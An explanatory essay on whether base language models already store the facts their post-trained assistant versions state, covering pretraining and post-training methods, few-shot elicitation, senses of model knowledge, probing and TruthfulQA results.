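# Do Base Language Models Already Know the Answers? The Gap Between Base and Assistant Models

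## Base models, assistant models and what separates them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one in two broad stages. During pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust it until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model. During post-training, they train the base model further until it answers questions and follows instructions in a dialogue, which makes it an assistant model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistant models, the only kind most people have used. A base model, by contrast, may well reply to a plain question with another question.

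Many researchers think the base model already has the answer. In their view, it learned the facts in pretraining, and post-training mostly taught it to answer questions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a model learns at each stage of training.

### Tokens, weights and probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or sometimes single characters. Developers usually choose the tokens with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that builds them up according to how often they occur. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" for years because they received tokens rather than separate letters.

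Given some text, a language model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These estimates depend on the model's weights (or parameters), the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). At each position, the training procedure compared the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusted the weights slightly to give that token more probability. The model learned facts only because they helped it predict text. For example, a model that gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" makes fewer errors on text that mentions France. Brown and colleagues listed as a limitation that this procedure weights every token equally, regardless of its importance.

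The probability of a longer continuation is a product. If $x$ is the text so far and $y$ a continuation made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of $y$ before position $t$. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, once the first is in place, 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4. To write text, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. The model is estimating how a document goes on, and a document that contains a question does not always go on with the answer.

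### What a base model does with a bare question

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) describe four ways base models respond to an instruction. The model may repeat the question, make up additional questions, add more context around the question, or answer in a way people do not like, for instance incoherently or unhelpfully. The researchers consider this expected, since base models were not trained to respond to queries.

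*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes GPT-3 outputs that illustrate these habits. One prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French, none with a frog in it. When shown a short program and asked what the list named C was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options, labelled A to D, and picked none. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in.

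Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate a point but did not select among the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 answers the question about the code roughly half the time. Since the same weights and prompt can produce either an answer or an exam paper, the exam paper is poor evidence that the model could not have answered. GPT-3 did answer the pumpkin question, but wrongly. To attribute that failure to behaviour, one must show that the same model does better in some other context. Lin and colleagues' category of bad answers includes both wrong answers like this one and replies that are merely clumsy.

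### How developers turn a base model into an assistant

According to Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, the term "post-training" began inside OpenAI and became public with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Lambert lists three post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual definitions lean towards the view that post-training mainly changes behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes pretraining as instilling "a broad base of information" and post-training as refining the resulting model for a particular use. The training signal each method supplies is a better guide than these definitions to how the method can change a model's weights.

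In supervised fine-tuning, the signal is a finished text. Somebody writes a good response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) gives this as the standard objective. Lowering it means raising the probability of each token of the desired response, which is the same arithmetic as pretraining with different text. For InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI built from GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts, with demonstrations from a team of some 40 contractors. A demonstration can contain a fact that the base model never met, so this is the obvious door through which new knowledge might enter.

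Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works without a model answer to copy. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each response a score $r$ that agreed with the rankings. The scores have an exact meaning: the reward model's probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)})$, so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The language model then writes responses of its own, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to maximise

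$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the supervised fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The language model's only feedback is a numerical score for text it generated.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a rule. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the example of checking a mathematical answer, and for code the rule can be a unit test. The reward can be just pass or fail. In the common set-up, the model writes a group of attempts at one problem and the algorithm favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from them, so the method depends on a model that already succeeds sometimes. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook for people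 who run such training, sums up the three methods as teaching form, taste and judgment.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as moving probability around within the distribution learned in pretraining, because the penalty on drift keeps the model near its starting point. This is a natural reading of the formula, though the penalty only discourages drift and doesn't prevent it. The paper's experiments are also deliberately small. One toy task is to produce a target string, and another is to solve a single maths problem.

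### What "alignment" means here

Lin and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together "alignment tuning", and much of the literature on base models uses "alignment" in the same sense, to mean fitting a model's responses to what its user wants. Ouyang and colleagues are careful to say that they aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who wrote the instructions, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

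*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) set a wider target than following instructions, which was a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. When Ouyang and colleagues told GPT-3 and InstructGPT to be toxic, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text. It was better aligned in the narrow sense of following instructions, but its output was less harmless.

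### Where the behavioural claim came from

The idea that a base model knows more than it shows goes back at least to the GPT-3 paper. The paper studied few-shot prompting, in which solved examples, typically 10 to 100, are placed before the real task and the model continues the pattern with no change to its weights. In one test, GPT-3 had to predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the passage should end there, so the model also gave probability to words that would continue the sentence. When fill-in-the-blank examples were added before the passage, its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%.

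Brown and colleagues also tested factual questions with no documents to consult. The table gives the percentage that GPT-3 answered correctly.

| Question set | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

GPT-3's score on WebQuestions nearly tripled when the prompt included solved examples. Examples about other questions can hardly have supplied the missing facts, so most of the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge already in its weights. Brown and colleagues suspected that the style of these questions or their answers was unfamiliar to GPT-3, and that the examples let it adapt. They could not say in general whether few-shot prompting teaches a model a new task or only helps it recognise one from its training, but for recalling facts the second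 explanation is much more plausible. But the TriviaQA score rose by only seven points, and even with examples GPT-3 got most of WebQuestions and Natural Questions wrong.

A year later, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used the same method to get a whole assistant. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, accurate helper, totalling about 4,600 words, without trying hard to optimise them. Putting this text before a user's message was enough to make a base model act as an assistant. The team left unprompted models out of the comparisons made by human judges, because such models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop at the end of a reply.

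Askell and colleagues then removed the prompt using a method they named context distillation, which trains a model to give, without the prompt, the same probabilities that the original model gives with it. People comparing the two preferred the prompted version only about 53% of the time. This supports the behavioural claim, because the prompt was the only outside information in this training, so the base model must already have known everything else the distilled assistant knew. The assistant was modest by later standards, though, and they report that their models "certainly do fabricate information" when people use them as general-purpose helpers.

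In the well-known InstructGPT comparison, contractors preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model almost certainly held fewer facts, since Brown and colleagues had found that scores on factual questions rise smoothly with size, so the contractors were rewarding something other than knowledge. The comparison shows how much a model's behaviour matters to the people using it, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of whether GPT-3 had the facts. Only about 15% of the prompts in one of the main datasets were questions to answer, and the largest category was text generation.

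In the same paper, people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of equal size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. Prompting therefore closed part of the gap. That prompt won a contest in which two of the authors each spent an hour looking for a good one, so a better prompt might have closed more. InstructGPT also wrote the frog story in French, although over 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English, so its French must have come from GPT-3.

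In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike wrote that one way to think of the training is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. They argued that the procedure could not teach the model much because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The view spread quickly. When rpglover64 (2023) asked on the forum LessWrong what fine-tuning had done to GPT-3, in *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, the top answer was that base models can already follow instructions, and that the ability is "veiled behind the more general interface". A more formal version of the view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, appeared the same year.

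The argument that post-training uses too little compute to matter no longer holds up. Lambert shows SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which pretraining falls from 67% of the two companies' compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. These shares cover everything the companies run, not the training of any one model, and compute is a crude measure of how many facts a model learns. Researchers also disagree about what post-training does. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites work finding that reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model could already produce, and other work finding that it leads to new capabilities. When an assistant answers a question that its base model got wrong, it is therefore unclear how much of the difference lies in what the two models know and how much in what they tend to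 write.

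## The claim stated exactly, and what it means for a model to know a fact

The behavioural claim puts nearly all of that difference down to what the two models tend to write. Stated as an argument, it has three premises:

1. The base model's weights already held the facts that the assistant states (the storage premise).
2. The base model would state those facts if its context called for an answer (the elicitation premise).
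3. Post-training changes how the model responds and adds few facts (the no-new-facts premise).

The conclusion is that when a base model fails a question its assistant answers, the cause is its behaviour and not a missing fact.

Storage alone is not enough for this conclusion. Suppose the weights hold a minor chemist's birthday, but no prompt can get the base model to produce it, and post-training builds the missing route from the question to the date. The assistant has then gained access to a stored fact, rather than a new fact or a habit of answering. The argument depends heavily on the elicitation premise because it excludes such cases.

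If the base model held everything the assistant states, post-training cannot have supplied any of it, so the storage premise implies the no-new-facts premise. But researchers test the two differently. They test storage by examining a particular base model, and no-new-facts by studying training itself, for instance by fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it and checking what it learns. Findings about training can also apply to assistants whose developers never released the base model.

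### Weak, strong and extended versions

The weak version of the claim is that the base model already knows most of the facts an assistant states. One could try to refute it by collecting many questions that an assistant answers correctly but its base model does not when asked plainly, then asking the base model those questions using several well-made prompts. If the base model still failed on most of them, that would be strong evidence against the weak version, but a few hundred persistent failures in ten thousand would not be.

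The strong version holds that base and assistant models differ only in behaviour, so one well-established exception refutes it. Exceptions are easy to find: an assistant that correctly gives its own version name probably learned it after pretraining, because most of its pretraining text is older than the name. Taken literally, the strong version is almost certainly false, and the interesting question is whether the exceptions go beyond trivia of this kind.

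In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) gave a base model only the part of alignment that retraining its final output layer can capture. It still fell short of the full assistant, particularly on school maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. This counts against the strong version of the claim only if the final layer can capture everything we would call behaviour. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to restrict behaviour in this way. The maths problems also test skill more than facts.

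The extended version also covers skills. One example is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds, in the wording that Vergara-Browne and colleagues quote, that "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use with users. A type of problem that the assistant solves reliably but the base model never solves, in any number of attempts, would count against the hypothesis. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability of solving a problem. Success is practically impossible below the lower one, which is close to zero, and reliable above the upper one. If training moved a problem from below the lower threshold to above the upper one, that would be good evidence of a new skill. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly separates latent capabilities, which can be brought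 out by prompting or by directly adjusting the network's internal state, from absent ones, which need training.

In all three versions, the elicitation premise is easier to confirm than to refute, because one good prompt shows that the base model could answer, but a better prompt may exist even after many have failed. A fair test therefore sets a limit in advance on the search for prompts and treats failure within that limit as evidence against the claim, though not as proof.

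### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long faced the same problem with people and animals. They distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does, a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake but still knows how to conjugate "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare measurably longer at puppet shows in which an object floats without support, as if surprised. Whether they drop a toy depends on their motor control as well as their knowledge.

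Some failures do come from missing knowledge. A person who speaks only English fails to understand Mandarin because they don't know it. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason, so researchers tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because Nim failed even when he didn't have to speak, Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

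A base model with a good few-shot prompt is in Nim's position. The prompt removes the most obvious obstacle, so the questions the model still fails are much better evidence of missing knowledge than its replies to bare questions.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't assume that models have knowledge in the human sense. They call the mistake of treating every failure as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". One of their examples comes from Hu and Frank, who tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They either asked the model which sentence is better or compared the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produced better results.

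Millière and Rathkopf regard asking a model to judge grammar as an auxiliary demand because it lowers the score and because judging grammar is conceptually separate from tracking it. By the same reasoning, following the convention that an answer comes after a question is auxiliary to knowing a chemist's birthday. It is harder to say whether retrieving the birthday, given the question, is also auxiliary. If no question gets the model to produce a stored fact, one could say that the model has a hidden competence, or that being able to retrieve the fact is part of knowing it.

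*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether researchers excuse errors in people that they would count against a model. Defenders of the behavioural claim run the opposite risk of excusing too much in a base model, since they can blame any wrong answer on the test conditions.

### Four senses of knowing a fact

Even under ideal conditions, we have to decide what a model must do to count as knowing something. At least four tests are in use, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its prediction.

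| Sense | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can read the fact from the activations | A small classifier picks out Berlin from the activations for a sentence about Germany |
| Completable | The model completes the fact in a familiar context | An encyclopedia paragraph stops just before the capital's name, and the model writes "Berlin" |
| Producible | The model sometimes gives the fact when asked | "Berlin" is the answer in 30 of 100 attempts |
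| Reliable | The model gives the fact however one asks | "Berlin" is almost always the answer, whatever the phrasing |

A model can pass one test of whether it knows a fact and fail another. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Much of the research they review would still count the fact as known, because it requires only one wording that works. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) call a fact "encoded" if the model reproduces it in any familiar context, and "known" only if the model answers across phrasings and directions. The ranking in the table is only a tendency, because a model can produce a fact by luck, or work it out from other facts, without being able to complete it in any particular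 passage.

The behavioural claim can be true in one sense of "would state" and false in another, so people who agree on the measurements can still disagree about whether the base model already knew the answers. Suppose an assistant reliably gives 1,000 birthdays. Its base model completes 950 of them in encyclopedia paragraphs, gives 700 at least occasionally after a few-shot prompt, and gives 400 reliably. The storage premise looks nearly right, since the base model can complete 95% of the dates. The elicitation premise holds for 70% of them if "would state" means "would sometimes state", but for only 40% if it means "would reliably state".

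It is also easy to test the base model for knowledge in one sense and the assistant for knowledge in another. If the base model has to complete paragraphs and the assistant has to answer questions, the results depend on how hard each test is as well as on what the models know. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat the prompt and sampling method as background conditions. Under this convention, a base model with a new prompt is still the same model, so its answers are direct evidence of what it could do. A fine-tuned copy is a different model, so using its answers as evidence about the base model requires a separate argument that the fine-tuning did not supply them.

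### Right answers by luck

The producible sense is the easiest to satisfy by accident. If a model has probability $p$ of giving the right answer on each independent attempt, the probability that it does so at least once in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A model that picks birthdays uniformly from 365 days has a probability $p = 1/365$ of being right on each attempt. Its chance of at least one right answer is under 3% in ten attempts, but $1-(364/365)^{1000}$, or about 94%, in 1,000 attempts. One right answer in 1,000 attempts is therefore no evidence that a model knows a birthday.

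In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in July, June and January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. With enough further attempts it would very likely have given the right date, but we wouldn't say that it had known the date all along.

We can test whether the model has information about the date by comparing its success rate with a guesser's. Someone guessing uniformly among 365 days would be right about 2.7 times in 1,000 attempts on average, so a model that is right 50 times has some information about the date. A single success is much stronger evidence when there are a million plausible answers than when the question is yes-or-no. Beating chance doesn't show that the model knows the exact date, though, because knowing only the season raises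 its chance per attempt to about 1 in 91.

Harding and Sharadin make a related point with an imaginary model that picks every token at random. It has some chance of writing any answer, but we would credit it with almost no abilities. They require a model's success to be reliable and not a coincidence before crediting it with an ability. If someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the right answer is no evidence that it can add. Few-shot prompts carry the same risk, because a prompt whose examples all have the answer "Paris" will make a base model seem to know about France. The examples need to have varied answers and leave out the facts under test.

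The number of facts a base model can learn from its training data is also limited. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on a statistical estimate of how much a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. This does not refute the storage premise, which covers only facts that the assistant states. But if an assistant gave nearly all of those birthdays correctly without looking them up, it would probably have learned some of them in post-training.

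### What a probe can show

The danger with the decodable sense is that the probe may have learned the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. They reasoned that ELMo could not have encoded these random tags, so only the probe could have learned them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

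| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe scored slightly higher on the real task but could also memorise almost any labelling, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang note that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from those activations.

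Others dispute how to interpret the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags create a task very different from language, one on which a pure memoriser does best. For example, "love" would always have to be a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that seemed unselective because it scored 74% on random tags, although other tests suggested otherwise. It also questions whether the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels. Low selectivity is best treated as inconclusive, which is also how *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it.

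Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for a specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early an internal state came in a chain of reasoning. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers still scored higher than this control.

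Arbitrary facts are easier to probe than grammar in one respect. A probe trained on 2,000 people's birthdays has learned nothing about anyone else's, so if it does well on new people, the information must come from the model. This inference does not work for facts with a pattern, such as nationality, which a probe could learn to guess from surnames.

Even then, the model's own computation may not use what the probe finds. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports that for 9% of its questions, a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A good probe result therefore supports the storage premise but provides little evidence about the elicitation premise, which depends on what the model itself can write.

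### Recognising an answer without recalling it

A model can fail to produce an answer and still pick it out of a list, as people sometimes do with an actor's name. Calderon and colleagues compare some of models' failures to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. Recognition does not fit neatly into the four senses. It is better evidence of knowledge than a probe, because the model's own output favours the right answer, but the model has still not produced the answer unaided. The list also helps with guessing, since random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

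Suppose a base model is asked about a fact with a good few-shot prompt. It always replies in the right format and picks the right answer from lists far more often than chance, but it never produces the answer without a list. The storage premise is then probably true of that fact, and the elicitation premise looks false. The model replies every time, so a failure to attempt an answer cannot be the explanation. If the assistant trained from this base model does produce the fact, and post-training did not teach it again, then post-training must have improved recall.

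### What philosophers require of knowledge

Some philosophers think that knowledge requires consistency, but none of the four senses requires a model's answers to be consistent with one another. Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and tried several of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do lay eggs. Under a strict definition, which requires beliefs to fit together, this contradiction means the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. Under a pragmatic definition, which requires a belief to support mostly correct predictions about relevant matters, the model does know this, because very few mammals lay eggs.

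Fierro and colleagues also consider an extreme view on which a model knows whatever it outputs. The behavioural claim fails by definition on that view, because a base model that does not write the answer does not know it. They advise against the view because it treats knowledge and assertion as the same thing. It is an interpretation of a broader definition, which 84% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists in their survey of 105 people disagreed with.

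Respondents to the same survey were also asked whether language models know anything now. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while among computer scientists 31% said no and 34% said yes. The behavioural claim does not depend on who is right, because it compares two models. Even if neither strictly knows anything, one can still ask whether post-training gave the assistant facts that the base model lacked.

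### Whether facts and behaviour can be separated

That comparison assumes that facts and behaviour are distinct, which is open to doubt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that the superficial alignment hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so its supporters and critics have argued about different things. Supporters pointed to how few examples it takes to adapt a base model, while critics took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after a few examples and showed that it often does not.

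A more basic worry is that a base model only assigns probabilities to text. One could say that, for such a model, storing the fact that Berlin is Germany's capital is just having a tendency to write "Berlin" in certain places. If so, it is unclear what it would mean for two models to store the same facts but behave differently.

A reasonable reply is that some tendencies are much more general than others. A habit of following questions with answers affects questions on every subject, whereas a tendency to write "Berlin" after "the capital of Germany is" affects very few. One can then ask how much information somebody has to add to a base model before it answers well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define this quantity as

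$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that, with access to the weights $\theta$, scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and all of these count towards its length.

Counting bits can show that a model's weights hold facts, without a definition of knowledge. Specifying one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so specifying 10,000 unrelated birthdays takes about 85,000 bits. If a 4,000-bit prompt lets a base model give nearly all of them, the prompt can have supplied fewer than 500 birthdays, so the rest must have come from the weights.

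The measure has no principled cutoff that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could find for how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so experiments give only upper bounds. The measure also suits facts better than skills. Ten thousand birthdays must each be learned separately, but the rules of long division fit in a short text, so a short program could either bring out a skill the base model already had or teach it a new one.

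## Why a base model can hold an answer and not give it

The elicitation premise needs an explanation of why a model that holds a fact would fail to state it. The usual explanation is that a base model treats a question as part of a document, and a short prompt rarely makes clear what kind of document it is.

### An average over documents

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a possible continuation and $d$ a kind of document. Then

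$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, d).$$

The first factor is the probability, given the prompt, that the document is of kind $d$. The second is the probability that $y$ comes next in a document of that kind. The prediction is therefore an average over kinds of document, weighted by how probable each kind is given the prompt.

The table uses invented numbers for the example question "What is the capital of France?" In a list of quiz questions, the next line is usually another question. In a forum post, it could be almost anything, and on a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ), it is nearly always the answer.

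| Kind of document | Chance that "Paris" comes next | Weight for the bare question | Weight with "Q:" and "A:" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz list | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Forum post | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| FAQ page | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Overall chance of "Paris" | | 0.215 | 0.91 |

For the bare question, the chance of "Paris" is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.215. Putting "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it makes an FAQ page by far the most likely source, which raises the chance of "Paris" to 0.91. The chance of "Paris" in each kind of document is the same in both cases, so the increase doesn't come from new knowledge about France.

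A cue moves the weights further when it is much more common in one kind of document than in another. To produce the shift in the table, the labels would have to be 190 times as likely around this question on an FAQ page as in a quiz list. That ratio is plausible for a conventional label but wouldn't be for the word "please".

Interpreting a probability of 0.215 for Paris requires knowing how the other 0.785 is distributed. If 0.78 goes to further quiz questions and forum chatter and 0.005 to other cities, the model names Paris in about 98% of the cases where it names any city, and its problem is almost entirely behavioural. If the whole 0.785 goes to Lyon, the model has the fact wrong. A test that only counts correct answers gives both models the same score.

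The formula also limits how much a prompt can help by changing the weights. An average can't exceed its largest term, so if the right birthday for a minor chemist has a probability of 0.02 on the most favourable kind of page, changing the weights can't raise its overall probability above 0.02. If no change of document type fixes a recall failure, the failure needs another explanation.

As a statement about text, the formula is the law of total probability. Whether a network sorts prompts by kind of document is an empirical question, and some outputs suggest that it does something similar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat, as described in *The Persona Selection Model*. The model closed a quotation mark and some brackets, then wrote the technical metadata found at the end of a Jupyter notebook,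 a type of file that mixes code and text. Even an assistant model like this one, which can certainly write a poem about cats, may continue the document instead of answering when the chat formatting is missing.

### When the documents are wrong

Some documents state falsehoods, so the same averaging can produce false answers. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used "imitative falsehood" to mean a false answer that the model's training text makes likely. They wrote 817 questions to draw out such answers, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped those it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They wrote the other 380 without this filter.

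The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 wrote "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers attributed this to larger models being better at learning what people write, including their misconceptions. To test whether the wording was to blame, they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. The original pattern also appeared in a separate family of models that had not been used to choose the questions, so the filter doesn't explain it either.

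It is easy to read too much into this result, though, because the scoring counted "I have no comment" as true. The table gives percentages for GPT-3. An answer is informative if it is relevant to the question.

| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
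| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

The small model's answers contained fewer falsehoods largely because they were less informative. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with model size, from 14.2% to 18.2%.

The last two rows, which bear directly on the behavioural claim, compare a prompt that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful with one that encouraged the opposite. With the same weights, 58.1% of answers were true under the first prompt and 12.5% under the second. Context evidently has a strong effect on whether the model repeats a misconception. But much of the gain came from noncommittal answers, and the truthful prompt beat the default one by only about three percentage points on answers that were both true and informative, so these results are weak evidence that GPT-3 held the correct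 answers.

Better evidence comes from a multiple-choice version of the test, in which the model assigns probabilities to true and false answers. Anthropic's early model scored worse as it got larger, as GPT-3 did. After context distillation, which trained the effect of a prompt into the weights, its scores began to rise again at the largest sizes. The prompt was a few thousand words of polite conversation and can't have contained corrections to hundreds of misconceptions, so the improvement must have come from what the base model had already learned.

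In that version, each answer's probability was calculated separately, so a superstition could score highest because it was familiar text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, instead listed the options under letters and had Anthropic's base models choose a letter. In this format, accuracy did not decline as the models got larger. The models had apparently learned which answers were true as well as which were popular, and the lettered list made the true answer the appropriate one to choose.

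The later models InstructGPT, WebGPT (a version of GPT-3 that could search the web) and Gopher all scored higher than the original GPT-3, but well below humans. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and its pretraining text was more heavily filtered towards scientific and other high-quality sources. Its higher score suggests that some of the problem lay in the pretraining text. Lin, Hilton and Evans extended the early results in a straight line and calculated that an InstructGPT with $10^{20}$ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version, though they expected faster progress in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credited post-training with improving GPT-4's factuality. The 2021 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The questions and answers have been public since then, so a recent model's high score might partly reflect training on them.

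### Authors and characters

Some researchers describe this mechanism in terms of which character the model is producing. In September 2022, a writer known as janus argued that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator, which can produce many different characters but isn't itself any of them. Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* retells janus's story about a user who got a dumb answer from the model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a smart one. On janus's view, the answer improved because the second prompt called for a text in which something clever answers the question, rather than a text about the question. This is only an anecdote, and the second answer might have been better by luck.

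Marks and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea into the persona selection model. During pretraining, the model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They also describe a stricter view, in which fine-tuning amounts to conditioning. Each training example is evidence about who is speaking, so it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the response. In terms of the formula, post-training would change $P(d \mid x)$ but not $P(y \mid x, d)$. This view is very close to the strong version of the behavioural claim.

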